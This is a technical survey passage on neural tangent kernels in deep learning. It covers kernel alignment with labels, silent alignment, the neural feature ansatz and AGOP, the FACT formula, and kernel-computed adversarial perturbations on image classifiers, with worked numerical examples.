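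The second part contains W twice, so any change in the output layer changes it directly. Doubling W would quadruple the second part and leave the first unchanged, which changes the kernel's shape even if no other layer moves. Tomihari tracked how far each group of parameters had moved from its starting point and found that the output layer changed fastest. However, the measurement divides each group's movement by the final value of that movement, so it shows that the output layer gets close to its final state earlier than the other layers, but not whether it moves far. Measuring the kernel distance between the model before and after reinforcement learning would show that directly, provided the trace is recorded too, because doubling W also changes the kernel's overall size.

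## How the kernel aligns with the labels

Kernel distance measures how far a kernel has turned, but not whether it has turned towards the task. We can check this by comparing the kernel with one built from the labels.

### Label alignment and effective rank

Suppose there are two classes, and each example has a label of +1 or −1. With the labels in a list y, the label kernel is K_Y = yyᵀ. Its entry is +1 for two examples of the same class and −1 for two examples of different classes. Label alignment is the cosine similarity between this kernel and the eNTK after centring:

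CKA(K, K_Y) = ⟨CKC, CK_YC⟩ / (‖CKC‖ ‖CK_YC‖)

where C is the identity matrix minus a matrix whose entries are all 1/N. Multiplying by C on both sides has the same effect as subtracting the average tangent feature. This is centred kernel alignment, or CKA, from Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*. It lies between 0 and 1 and ignores the kernel's overall scale. When the classes have equal size, it simplifies to yᵀKy / (N‖CKC‖).

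Effective rank here means the entropy version, exp(−Σ μᵢ ln μᵢ), where μᵢ is the i-th eigenvalue divided by the sum of all eigenvalues. It equals N when all N eigenvalues are equal and 1 when only one is nonzero.

In a hypothetical case with four examples, two from each class, the kernel starts with 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 everywhere else. Training raises the entries for pairs in the same class to 0.8 and lowers those for pairs in different classes to 0.2.

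| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue of the constant pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Eigenvalue of the label pattern (1, 1, −1, −1) | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Eigenvalue of (1, −1, 0, 0) and of (0, 0, 1, −1) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Alignment without centring | 0.19 | 0.53 |
| CKA | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Effective rank after centring | 3 | 1.98 |

Centring removes the constant pattern, so the CKA after training is 1.4/√(1.4² + 0.2² + 0.2²), or 0.98. The effective rank doesn't depend on the labels, so if the labels were (1, −1, 1, −1), it would still be 1.98, but the CKA would be 0.14.

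The starting kernel treats all examples alike, which gives it a CKA of 1/√(N−1) for N examples. This is 0.58 for four examples, the starting value here, but 0.10 for a hundred, so CKA values from samples of different sizes are not comparable.

### Measurements on image classifiers

Baratin and colleagues (2021) tracked both measures in VGG19, a 19-layer convolutional network, as it trained on CIFAR-10. They computed the centred kernel for all ten classes on batches of 100 images. The label list had a 1 for each image's correct class and a 0 for each of the other nine.

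By the time the network fitted all its training images, the largest and the average eigenvalue had both grown more than a hundredfold. The large eigenvalues grew faster than the small ones, so the effective rank fell early in training to less than 10% of its initial value. The top 40 of the 1,000 eigenvalues then accounted for more than 70% of the trace. The kernel's CKA with the labels rose during training, as it did in a ResNet18 and in a fully connected network on MNIST.

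The same change is directly visible in a smaller network that Baratin and colleagues trained to tell whether a point in a square lies inside a disk. After some training, the kernel's leading eigenvectors showed the disk's boundary, and the ratio of the 20th eigenvalue to the first had fallen from 1.5% to 0.2%.

Baratin and colleagues also gave some of the CIFAR-10 training images random labels. While test accuracy was rising, the CKA was much higher on test images, whose labels were correct, than on training images. We would expect this gap if the kernel follows the true classes. For example, in a two-class problem with a quarter of the labels flipped, a kernel perfectly aligned with the true labels has a CKA of only about 0.25 with the resulting set of labels. With many random labels, the effective rank on training images stayed low while test accuracy rose, and went up again when the network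 began to overfit.

Another experiment used 10,000 ordinary MNIST digits and 1,000 difficult examples, which were either digits with random labels or images of Japanese characters. The CKA rose faster and further on the ordinary digits. It also rose on the Japanese characters, which have a pattern to learn, unlike the random labels, but it did so later. The kernel therefore adapts to easy examples before difficult ones, and the difference was larger in deeper networks.

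The layerwise eNTKs align with the labels to different degrees. In VGG19, several intermediate layers reached a CKA above 0.5, while the layers nearest the output stayed lower. Baratin and colleagues had expected alignment to increase steadily towards the output and had no explanation for the lower values there. Reducing the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.003 left the effective rank about three times higher after its early drop.

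Later measurements confirm that the kernel grows and becomes more concentrated during training. In *Beyond Scaling Curves*, Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues (2025) trained networks of many sizes on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and computed the kernel on test images. The trace increased throughout training, and the effective rank fell for most of it. They report that their results appear to be independent of alignment. The formulas for the trace and effective rank don't use the labels, so the kernel can grow and become more concentrated without becoming better aligned with them.

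A kernel can also be well aligned with the labels before training. *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime* (2026) reports that alignment was strong from the start in a five-layer fully connected network on all of CIFAR-10, and that it stayed strong through training. This happens because similar inputs tend to have similar labels, and even an untrained kernel gives pairs of similar inputs a high score. High alignment at the end of training is therefore evidence of feature learning only if alignment was lower at initialisation.

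### Deriving alignment in a two-layer linear network

Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, derive alignment from gradient flow in the network f(x) = v · Wx, where the matrix W holds the first-layer weights and the list v holds the second-layer weights. The target is s β · x, where the unit vector β is the target direction and s is its strength. The derivative of f with respect to v is Wx, and the derivatives with respect to W are the products of the entries of v and x, so the kernel is

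K(x, x') = (Wx) · (Wx') + ‖v‖² x · x'

The second term weights all input directions equally, so only the first term, the layerwise eNTK of the second layer, can give more weight to the target direction.

Assume that the data are whitened, meaning that they vary equally and independently in every direction. Gradient flow on the averaged squared loss then gives

dv/dt = W(sβ − Wᵀv) and dW/dt = v(sβ − Wᵀv)ᵀ

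If the weights start small, the output is a product of two small quantities, so Wᵀv is negligible next to sβ. Write p = Wβ for the hidden layer's response to the target direction. The equations become

dv/dt = s p and dp/dt = s v

The sum v + p grows as e^(st) and the difference v − p shrinks as e^(−st), so p and v soon become nearly equal. The hidden layer's response to every other direction stays as small as it was. Putting p ≈ v into the kernel gives

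K(x, x') ≈ ‖v‖² [x · x' + (β · x)(β · x')]

The new term is a rank-one label kernel, equal to the product of the targets at x and x' divided by s².

For example, let s = 1 and start with v, p and the response to some other direction at right angles, each with squared length 0.0001. The kernel columns give K(x, x) for a unit input x along each direction.

| Time | Kernel, target direction | Kernel, other direction | Ratio | Loss |
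|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.00075 | 0.00048 | 1.58 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 0.0055 | 0.0028 | 1.93 | 99.5% |
| 5 | 1.05 | 0.52 | 2.00 | 23% |
| End | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% |

By time 2, the kernel has nearly reached its final shape, while the loss has fallen by only half a percent. After that, the kernel grows several hundredfold with almost no change in shape. Starting with squared lengths of 0.000001 would delay the fall in the loss by about 2.3 units of time but would not delay the alignment.

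Atanasov and colleagues find that, by the end of training, the kernel of a linear network with L layers favours the target direction by a factor of L, which is only two for a two-layer network. If the inputs vary in 100 directions, the kernel's alignment with the labels is L/√(L² + 99) after training. It rises from 0.10 at initialisation to 0.20 in a network with two layers and 0.71 in one with ten. Shan and Bordelon (2021) reach the same formula in *A Theory of Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment and Its Influence on Training* and test whether depth has the same effect in ReLU networks on MNIST. The networks started with similar alignment, and the deeper ones ended with higher alignment.

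### Silent alignment

Atanasov and colleagues call this sequence the silent alignment effect, because the kernel turns towards the target before the loss shows any sign of it. It has a useful consequence for the final function. The network learns almost nothing while the kernel is turning, and afterwards only the kernel's scale changes, which does not affect where training ends. The final function is therefore kernel regression with the final kernel:

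f(x) ≈ k(x) · K⁻¹y

with an error that shrinks as the initial weights shrink. The network has learned features, and yet a single fixed kernel describes its predictions.

Atanasov and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on 1,000 whitened MNIST images of zeros and ones. The kernel's alignment with the labels levelled off at around time 50, before the loss and the kernel's scale began to change at around time 300. Regression with the final kernel matched the network's predictions on test images, but regression with the initial kernel did not. A wide residual network trained with Adam on 100 whitened CIFAR-10 images behaved similarly.

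The kernel aligns with the labels before the loss starts to fall only if the initial weights are small. In linear networks with three or more layers, smaller initial weights delay the alignment and the fall in the loss by the same factor, so the ratio between their times does not change. In simulations, the alignment still came first.

With several outputs, the slowest one has to align before the network starts to fit the fastest one. If two targets have strengths 1 and 0.1, and the weights have an initial squared length of 0.0001, the weaker target takes about 10 units of time to align. In a two-layer network, the stronger target is half fitted after about 5 units, before the weaker one has aligned.

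Whitening is a more demanding condition. If the data vary more in some directions than in others, the kernel first turns towards Σβ instead of β, where Σ is the data's covariance matrix. For example, if the variance is 4 along the first input and 1 along the second, and the target depends equally on both, Σβ points 31° away from β. The kernel then turns back by this angle while the loss is falling. Regression with the final kernel still gives the right function in a linear network, but in a ReLU network it no longer matches the trained network exactly.

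Atanasov and colleagues tested how silent alignment depends on whitening, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images whitened to different degrees. The less they whitened the images, the longer the kernel kept changing direction and the worse the final kernel predicted the network's outputs, although it remained much better than the initial kernel. Because each image has 3,072 values, more than the number of images, full whitening makes the images all perpendicular to one another. Silent alignment therefore works best when whitening has removed the similarities between training images that a classifier would normally use.

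### Other explanations of alignment

Shan and Bordelon ask what a kernel would do if it changed only to speed up training. They leave neural networks aside and let the tangent features themselves follow gradient descent on the next step's loss, at a feature learning rate γ. With the residuals σ, the matrix K + γσσᵀ then stays constant during training. If the outputs start at zero, σ starts at −y and ends at zero, so the final kernel is

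K = K₀ + γyyᵀ

In this model, requiring fast training is enough to produce alignment. Shan and Bordelon also found that alignment sped up training in a real network, which learned to separate odd from even MNIST digits. The network trained faster than it would have with its initial kernel, even when they scaled that kernel up to the size of the final one, so the change in the kernel's shape accounted for part of the speed.

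They then looked at how gradient descent produces alignment in a two-layer ReLU network with one output. Their approximation assumes that no neuron switches between active and inactive on any training input. Under this assumption, the second layer's part of the kernel grows much faster along the label pattern than along other patterns, while the first layer's part grows equally in all directions.

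In networks with several outputs, Shan and Bordelon found that the kernel of each class score aligned more with its own class than with the others, which they call kernel specialisation. In a network trained on a mixture of ten Gaussian clusters, the first layer's part of each class kernel grew about twice as fast towards its own class as towards the other nine. The second layer's part is the same for every class, so only the first layer's part can specialise. A trace kernel averages over the classes, so it does not show this difference.

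In *An Adaptive Tangent Feature Perspective of Neural Networks*, LeJeune and Alemohammad (2023) look for the smallest combined change in the features and weights that fits the data. If the features can change without restriction, the best solution stretches them by a factor m along a single direction, which adds a label kernel with coefficient m² − 1 to the kernel. The factor m is close to 1 when the initial features can already fit the targets with small weights, and it grows as the task gets harder.

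An experiment with 500 MNIST images of twos and threes tested this prediction. One network learned targets that the features of a random network could represent exactly, and another learned only the signs of those targets. The second task was harder, and the kernel of the network trained on it ended up more aligned with its labels.

The three accounts agree on the form of the final kernel but not on what determines the size of the label part:

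| Account | Final kernel, up to scale | Set by |
|---|---|---|
| Atanasov and colleagues: linear network, small initial weights | K₀ + (L − 1) × label kernel | Number of layers L |
| Shan and Bordelon: features that speed up training | K₀ + γ × label kernel | Feature learning rate γ |
| LeJeune and Alemohammad: smallest change that fits the data | K₀ + (m² − 1) × label kernel | Difficulty of the task for the initial kernel |

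If a task's difficulty determines how much the kernel aligns with the labels, comparing the final alignment of two networks trained on different tasks may show which task was harder for the initial kernel, not which network learned better features.

### Does alignment improve generalisation?

Cortes and colleagues prove that a kernel with alignment ρ with the labels admits a classifier with an error rate of at most 1 − ρ/Γ, where Γ is at least 1 and grows when some inputs have much larger kernel entries than others. With Γ = 1, the error is at most 10% when ρ = 0.9 and at most 50% when ρ = 0.5, which for two equally common classes is no better than guessing. The theorem requires the alignment over the whole data distribution, so a high value on the training examples does not meet its condition.

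Adding a label kernel need not change any prediction. Let f̂(x) = k(x) · K⁻¹y be the prediction of kernel regression, and add c f̂(x)f̂(x') to the kernel. On the training inputs f̂ equals y, so the kernel matrix becomes K + cyyᵀ. Writing q for y · K⁻¹y, we get

(K + cyyᵀ) K⁻¹y = (1 + cq) y

The regression coefficients therefore shrink from K⁻¹y to K⁻¹y/(1 + cq). For a new input, the list of kernel values becomes k(x) + c f̂(x)y, and its product with K⁻¹y is (1 + cq) f̂(x). The factors cancel, so the prediction is still f̂(x).

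For the two training examples with a cross-entry of 0.8 and targets 1 and −1, the prediction at the new input was 0.5. Adding the label kernel with c = 1 raises the uncentred alignment from 0.11 to 0.77, and the network would learn the labels 11 times as fast, but the prediction stays at 0.5. LeJeune and Alemohammad prove the corresponding result for features that can change without restriction. In Atanasov and colleagues' linear networks, regression with the kernel from any point in training also gives the same final function.

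Alignment can improve predictions only if the kernel also changes in some other way or training stops before the network fits the noise. LeJeune and Alemohammad obtain different predictions when they let each weight matrix adapt separately, which favours solutions that change the weights in only a few directions. In their harder MNIST task, the kernel grew especially large for images near the boundary between the classes, a change the label kernel does not describe.

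Baratin and colleagues trained a linear model with one useful feature and ten noise features. After each step, they rescaled the kernel's directions in proportion to the remaining error along each one. On 50 training points, the model fit the noise more slowly and had a lower test error than with ordinary gradient descent. The rescaling favors the directions with the largest errors, whether those errors come from signal or noise, so it helps only if the signal is stronger than the noise.

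Alignment and accuracy rose together in an experiment by Wang, Engel and colleagues (2022), in *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*. They trained the same two-layer network on synthetic data with different optimisers. The test error was 0.32 for lazy training, 0.36 with full-batch gradient descent, 0.24 with small batches and a large learning rate, and 0.21 with Adam. The hidden layer's kernel was most aligned with the labels under Adam. Having a few dominant directions was not enough for accurate predictions. A network that started from weights with a few very large values also had such directions after training, but it predicted worse than a constant would. Wang and colleagues conclude that the dominant directions have to match those of the target, and note that alignment can either help or hurt generalisation.

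In Shan and Bordelon's analysis of the two-layer ReLU network, the kernel aligns with the training labels even though the inputs and labels are random and there is nothing to generalise. Alignment on training examples can therefore reflect memorisation. Alignment on held-out examples with correct labels is better evidence of generalisation, but it is not independent of test accuracy. If the kernel gains a part proportional to f(x)f(x'), as in all three accounts, that part matches the held-out labels exactly when the network's predictions do. Unlike test accuracy, kernel alignment also shows when the kernel changes and in which layers.

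A single alignment value also doesn't show how the labels are spread over the eigenvectors. Suppose a kernel has eigenvalues 4, 2 and 1. One target lies entirely along the second eigenvector, and another has a third of its squared length along the first and two thirds along the third. Both targets have an uncentred alignment of 0.44. Under gradient flow with this kernel fixed, the squared error after one unit of time is 1.8% of its starting value for the first target and 9% for the second.

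Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, measure alignment by the cumulative share of the target in the kernel's leading eigenvectors. If one target has a larger share than another however many leading eigenvectors are counted, the kernel needs fewer examples to learn the first target. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) tracks the share in each eigenvector during training and finds that larger learning rates shift more of the target onto the leading eigenvectors.

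The labels may also be the wrong target late in training, when the network has already fitted most of them. *Spectral Reach* (2026) replaces them with the loss gradient g, taken with respect to the outputs, and divides by the trace:

χ = g · Kg / (‖g‖² tr K)

χ is the average of the kernel's normalised eigenvalues, weighted by how much of the remaining error lies along each eigenvector. A low value means the network still has to learn patterns to which its kernel responds weakly. χ depends both on how the error lines up with the eigenvectors and on how concentrated the eigenvalues are, so a change in either can change χ.

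Label alignment does not identify features that distinguish examples within a class. In *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), a toy dataset with two clusters gets a high score because its kernel has large positive entries within each class and negative entries between classes. Any further structure within a class can only lower the score. Suppose a network separates animals from vehicles, and its centred kernel has a single nonzero eigenvalue of 4, along the class pattern, so the CKA is 1. If the network also learns to tell cats from dogs and cars from trucks, the kernel may gain two more eigenvectors, each with an eigenvalue of 4. The CKA then falls to 4/√48, or 0.58, even though the network has learned more about the images. Finding such features requires comparing the kernel's eigenvectors with specific candidates, such as the waves over the input numbers that Lin looked for in networks trained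 on modular addition.

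## How the kernel relates to gradients with respect to the input

Label alignment shows whether a network responds strongly along the label pattern, but not which input properties it uses. The gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓf(x), gives more direct evidence of this. The eNTK does not contain the input gradient, but the two share a factor in the first layer.

### The first-layer kernel and the input gradient

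Suppose a network's first layer multiplies the input by a weight matrix W. Then f(x) = g(Wx), where g stands for everything after that multiplication. Let δ(x) be the gradient of g at Wx, with one entry per first-layer neuron. The derivative of f with respect to the weight from input j to neuron i is δᵢ(x)xⱼ, so the first layer's part of the kernel factors in the same way as any other layer's:

K₁(x, x') = (δ(x) · δ(x'))(x · x')

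If the input moves by Δx instead, Wx moves by WΔx, so the input gradient is

∇ₓf(x) = Wᵀδ(x)

Its length is at most ‖W‖‖δ(x)‖, where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W stretches any vector. The diagonal kernel entry K₁(x, x) is ‖δ(x)‖²‖x‖². Together these give

‖∇ₓf(x)‖ ≤ ‖W‖ √K₁(x, x) / ‖x‖

A large input gradient therefore requires a large K₁(x, x), large first-layer weights or a small input. For example, if ‖x‖ = 10 and ‖W‖ = 2, an input gradient of length 5 requires K₁(x, x) to be at least 625. The full K(x, x) gives a looser bound on the gradient because the other layers can only add to K₁(x, x).

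A large kernel entry does not imply a large input gradient, because the terms summed in Wᵀδ(x) can cancel. Take two ReLU neurons with the same incoming weights and with outgoing weights 10 and −10. Their contributions cancel, so the output and the input gradient are zero everywhere. But δ(x) is (10, −10) wherever the neurons are active, so K₁(x, x) is 200‖x‖² there. The kernel entry is large because a small change to either neuron's incoming weights would break the cancellation.

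For the linear model f(x) = θ · x, the gradient with respect to the input is θ, which can grow from zero to any size during training while the kernel stays constant.

The two-neuron network from the first section shows why it matters which layer's kernel we use. Doubling w₁ and halving v₁ more than tripled K(1, 1) without changing the function. But the first layer's part of K(1, 1) fell from 0.25 to 0.0625. The slope stayed at 0.5, while the bound on it fell from 0.71 to 0.56.

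### How the kernel varies with the input

The kernel's size is a poor guide to the input gradient, but its slope gives the gradient's change during training. Differentiating the one-step identity with respect to x gives

Δ∇ₓf(x) ≈ −η Σ ∇ₓK(x, x') ℓ'(x')

In the linear model, ∇ₓK(x, x') is x', and the formula reduces to the ordinary gradient step on θ.

The kernel also defines a way to measure distances between inputs. Let G(x) be the matrix with entries

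Gₐᵦ(x) = ∂²K(x, x') / ∂xₐ∂x'ᵦ, evaluated at x' = x

Since K(x, x') is the dot product of two tangent features, each entry is the dot product of two derivatives of the tangent feature, one along input a and one along input b. For a small movement Δx,

‖∇f(x + Δx) − ∇f(x)‖² ≈ Δx · G(x)Δx

G is therefore a metric on input space, although it can give zero length to some movements. It measures how fast the tangent feature changes as the input moves. Because the order of differentiation does not matter, G also measures how easily training can change the slope of f. To first order, moving the parameters a small distance ε can change the slope along a unit direction u by at most ε√(u · G(x)u).

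For the deep linear networks that Atanasov and colleagues studied, the final kernel is proportional to x · x' + (L − 1)(β · x)(β · x'), where β is the target direction and L the number of layers. Its metric is proportional to I + (L − 1)ββᵀ, so moving the input along β changes the tangent feature √L times as much as moving it the same distance perpendicular to β. This ratio is 1.4 for two layers and 3.2 for ten. The output changes only along β, but the tangent feature also changes in the perpendicular directions, so further training could make the network sensitive to them.

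For ReLU networks, the metric exists only away from the boundaries where neurons switch on or off. In the infinite-width limit, these boundaries are everywhere. The squared change in the tangent feature is then proportional to the distance moved, not to its square, so the second derivative is infinite. For a wide ReLU network, it's safer to measure the change over a small fixed distance and report that distance.

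### The average gradient outer product

The input gradient differs from one input to the next. The average gradient outer product (AGOP) summarises it over a dataset:

AGOP = (1/N) Σ ∇ₓf(x) ∇ₓf(x)ᵀ

The average squared slope of f along a unit direction u is u · AGOP u. The outputs therefore change most when the inputs move along the leading eigenvector of the AGOP.

The neural feature ansatz is the proposal that the first layer's weights come to have the same structure. An ansatz is an assumed form for an answer, and here the form is

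WᵀW ∝ AGOPᵅ

for some power α > 0. Since u · WᵀWu is ‖Wu‖², the matrix WᵀW records how strongly the first layer amplifies each input direction. According to the ansatz, it amplifies most the directions to which the output is most sensitive. For later layers, the activations entering the layer take the place of x.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed the relation in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022). They found a correlation above 0.97 between the entries of the two matrices in the first layer on a range of classification tasks. *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (2024) points out that the AGOP of a trained predictor comes to resemble that of the target function with surprisingly few training samples. If both relations hold, the first-layer weights show which input directions the task depends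 on.

### The link to tangent kernels

Putting ∇ₓf(x) = Wᵀδ(x) into the definition gives

AGOP = WᵀBW, with B = (1/N) Σ δ(x)δ(x)ᵀ

*Feature learning as alignment* (Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala, 2024) connects the ansatz to tangent kernels this way. It calls the dot product δ(x) · δ(x') the pre-activation tangent kernel, and multiplying this by x · x' gives K₁(x, x'). If B were the identity, the ansatz would hold automatically with α = 1. Otherwise, whether it holds depends on how B aligns with W.

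To test this, Beaglehole and colleagues trained a network on normally distributed inputs, with the target x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄ + x₄x₅ + x₅x₁ and further input coordinates that did not affect it. After training, B was far from the identity, since the standard deviation of its eigenvalues was 5.9 times their mean. WᵀW and the AGOP still had a cosine similarity of 0.93. When they replaced B with a matrix that had the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors, the similarity fell to 0.53. The match therefore required B's eigenvectors to line up with W.

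Gradient descent tends to produce this alignment. After a short time t of gradient flow, the first-layer weights have changed by

ΔW = −t Σ ℓ'(x) δ(x)xᵀ

Let X hold the inputs as rows, E the loss derivatives on its diagonal, and P the N×N matrix of values δ(x) · δ(x'). Then

ΔWᵀΔW = t² XᵀE P EX

ΔWᵀBΔW = (t²/N) XᵀE P² EX

The first expression is the WᵀW of the weight change, and the second is its AGOP. They differ only in the power of P, and P and P² have the same eigenvectors. If P has one dominant eigenvalue, the two expressions are nearly proportional.

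Beaglehole and colleagues prove that, at the start of training, the similarity of these two matrices approaches 1 for very wide networks with smooth activations and inputs spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere. Under these conditions, the dominant part of P is a matrix of equal entries, so both expressions reduce to a single direction, the sum of the inputs weighted by their labels. The theorem therefore requires a target with a linear part. The five-variable target has none, so the theorem does not explain the 0.93.

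The ansatz fails when the first layer barely changes. Beaglehole and colleagues found that, with large initial weights, WᵀW stayed close to the identity and the AGOP reflected the relevant directions only slightly. WᵀW and the AGOP can differ more in the kernel regime. If a wide network learns a linear target in d dimensions without changing W much, WᵀW is nearly proportional to the identity and the AGOP is proportional to ββᵀ. Their cosine similarity is then about 1/√d, or 0.1 when d = 100.

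Beaglehole and colleagues restored the relation by controlling how far each layer moved. Their method fixes the length of each layer's step, with a long step in the first layer and short steps in the others. On the five-variable task, the similarity came close to 1 whatever the size of the initial weights, and the learned directions matched the target's more closely.

### When the ansatz fails

In a deep linear network, the power α depends on the number of layers. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, assume gradient flow from balanced weights, which means that W₂ᵀW₂ = W₁W₁ᵀ for each pair of neighbouring layers. For two layers the AGOP is then

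W₁ᵀW₂ᵀW₂W₁ = W₁ᵀ(W₁W₁ᵀ)W₁ = (W₁ᵀW₁)²

Repeating the substitution for L layers gives (W₁ᵀW₁)ᴸ, so the ansatz holds exactly with α = 1/L. Balanced weights stay balanced under gradient flow. If the weights start unbalanced, weight decay of strength λ shrinks the imbalance as e^(−2λt), so the relation holds in the long run.

The usual measurements are not very sensitive to α. Suppose WᵀW has eigenvalues 9 and 1 in a balanced five-layer linear network. The AGOP then has eigenvalues 59,049 and 1. Raising it to the correct power, 1/5, recovers 9 and 1, while a power of 1/2 gives 243 and 1. Yet the cosine similarity between the two resulting matrices is 0.994, because the largest eigenvalue dominates both.

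The similarity can also be high before training. In one of Tansley and colleagues' experiments, on a network with five linear layers followed by a ReLU layer, the similarity at α = 1/5 was 0.915 before training and 1.000 after it. We therefore can't infer much about learning from a final value of 0.9 unless we also know the initial value.

With nonlinear activations, the ansatz can fail even when the network fits the target perfectly. Tansley and colleagues consider the target relu(x₁) + relu(x₂) on inputs spread evenly over a square centred on zero. A network with two hidden neurons represents it exactly with W equal to the identity. Each component of the gradient is 1 on half the square, and both are 1 on a quarter of it, so the AGOP has 1/2 on the diagonal and 1/4 off it. WᵀW is the identity, and no positive power of the AGOP is proportional to it.

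This failure barely affects standard similarity measures. With α = 1/2, the cosine similarity is 0.966, and the Pearson correlation, which first subtracts each matrix's average entry, is exactly 1. The counterexample rules out the ansatz as an exact law, but the matrices it relates can still be strongly correlated.

Adding a third neuron with incoming weights (1, 1) and outgoing weight 0 makes the ansatz hold exactly with α = 1 without changing the function, though weight decay would remove this unused neuron. Like the eNTK, WᵀW depends on how the parameters express the function, while the AGOP depends only on the function and the data.

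Tansley and colleagues also show that matching the target's AGOP is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good fit. Adding a constant to a function leaves its AGOP unchanged, however large the error becomes. A close fit can also have a very different AGOP from the target's. For example, x₂ alone approximates the target x₂ + (1/n) cos(n²x₁), with x₁ spread evenly between −π and π. For n = 10, the small, rapid oscillations along x₁ barely affect the error, which is never more than 0.1, but they dominate the target's AGOP. The average squared slope along x₁ is 50 for the target and zero for the approximation, so the cosine similarity of their AGOPs is only 0.02.

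### An alternative from the conditions at convergence

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, in *FACT*, derive a replacement from the fact that gradients vanish when training converges. The paper first appeared as *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025). With weight decay λ and a loss averaged over N examples, the first-layer weights at convergence satisfy

λW + (1/N) Σ ℓ'(x) δ(x)xᵀ = 0

Multiplying by Wᵀ from the left turns Wᵀδ(x) into the input gradient:

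WᵀW = −(1/λN) Σ ℓ'(x) ∇ₓf(x) xᵀ

The right-hand side is the FACT matrix. Unlike the ansatz, the formula has no power to choose and gives WᵀW exactly, including its scale.

Solving the first equation for W also gives a direct link to the eNTK. The sum of all the squared first-layer weights is

tr(WᵀW) = (1/λN)² Σ Σ ℓ'(x) ℓ'(x') K₁(x, x')

with both sums over the training inputs. The first-layer kernel and the loss derivatives that remain at convergence therefore fix the total size of the first-layer weights.

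The FACT formula holds at convergence but can fail earlier in training, as a one-weight model shows. Let f(x) = wx, with one example at x = 1, target 1, squared loss σ²/2, where σ is the residual f(x) − 1, and weight decay λ = 0.1. Training converges at w = 0.909, where weight decay leaves a residual of −0.091. The formula then gives 0.091 × 0.909 / 0.1 = 0.826, which equals w². Before convergence, at w = 0.5, it gives 2.5, while w² is 0.25.

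Boix-Adsera and colleagues compared the predictions in the first layer of five-layer ReLU networks trained with squared loss. They also used the symmetric version (FFᵀ)^½ of the FACT matrix, F, because F is symmetric only at exact convergence. Each entry is a Pearson correlation with WᵀW.

| Data | Weight decay | AGOP^½ | FACT | FACT, symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1,000 images | 0.0001 | 0.899 | 0.890 | 0.956 |
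| MNIST, 60,000 images | 0.0001 | 0.909 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | 0.001 | 0.793 | 0.830 | 0.929 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | 0.0001 | 0.722 | 0.896 | 0.943 |

An exact identity should give 1 everywhere. The lower values on CIFAR-10 are possible because training stopped when the loss on a batch fell to 0.001, before the gradient was exactly zero.

They also built a case in which the ansatz fails almost completely. The target is 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and all but one in 100,000 inputs are the point (1, 1, 0, 0). At that point the function has a small slope along x₁ and x₂ and none along x₃ and x₄, so the first two inputs dominate the AGOP. The weights must still represent x₃x₄, whose coefficient is 50 times larger. After training, the AGOP's cosine similarity with WᵀW was below 0.068, while FACT's was 0.994. Real data are rarely this lopsided, but the example shows that the AGOP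 depends on how often the data make the function steep in each direction, whereas the weights have to represent the whole function.

FACT is less useful than the AGOP for following a network through training. In the CIFAR-10 runs, FACT's correlation with WᵀW was low for most epochs and rose sharply near the end. The FACT formula also does not apply without weight decay, whereas the AGOP can be used throughout training, with or without weight decay.

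The difference in accuracy between the two formulas hardly matters for Recursive Feature Machines, which Radhakrishnan and colleagues introduced. A Recursive Feature Machine fits a kernel model, uses its AGOP to set a matrix W, replaces each input x with Wx, and repeats. For a Gaussian kernel of width s, the metric G is WᵀW/s², so each round reshapes this metric according to the predictor's sensitivity. Average accuracy over 120 tabular datasets was 85.1% with the AGOP, 85.2% with FACT, and 83.7% with a fixed kernel. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) reports that these machines can also show grokking on modular arithmetic.

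### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier wrong. With labels y = ±1 and a limit of ε on the change to each pixel, the best single step is

x̃ = x − yε sign(∇ₓf(x))

Changing every input value by ε, each in the direction that favours the wrong class, moves the output towards that class, to first order, by ε times the sum of the absolute slopes of the output with respect to those values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If the absolute slope along each is 0.01, a barely visible change of 8/255 per value moves the output by about 0.96.

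In the kernel regime, an attacker can calculate this step without training a network or seeing its weights. The trained output is k(x) · K⁻¹y when the initial outputs are zero. Writing α for the coefficients K⁻¹y, the input gradient is

∇ₓf(x) = Σ αᵢ ∇ₓK(x, xᵢ)

which requires only the kernel and the labelled training data. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, tested this attack on wide two-layer networks trained with small learning rates on MNIST and on the cars and aeroplanes in CIFAR-10. The gradients from the kernel stayed closely aligned with those of the network throughout training. The kernel's perturbations lowered the network's accuracy about as much as perturbations computed from its own weights, and eventually drove it to 0%. The test covers only networks close to the kernel regime, where the infinite-width kernel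 already predicts the outputs.

Tsilivis and Kempe then split the kernel's prediction by eigenvector. For eigenvector vᵢ with eigenvalue λᵢ, the feature is

f⁽ⁱ⁾(x) = (k(x) · vᵢ)(vᵢ · y)/λᵢ

and the features add up to the full prediction. They call a feature useful if its sign predicts the label of held-out images better than guessing, and robust if it still does so after a perturbation chosen against it. They calculated features for several fully connected and convolutional kernels, using 50,000 MNIST images and 10,000 images of cars and aeroplanes.

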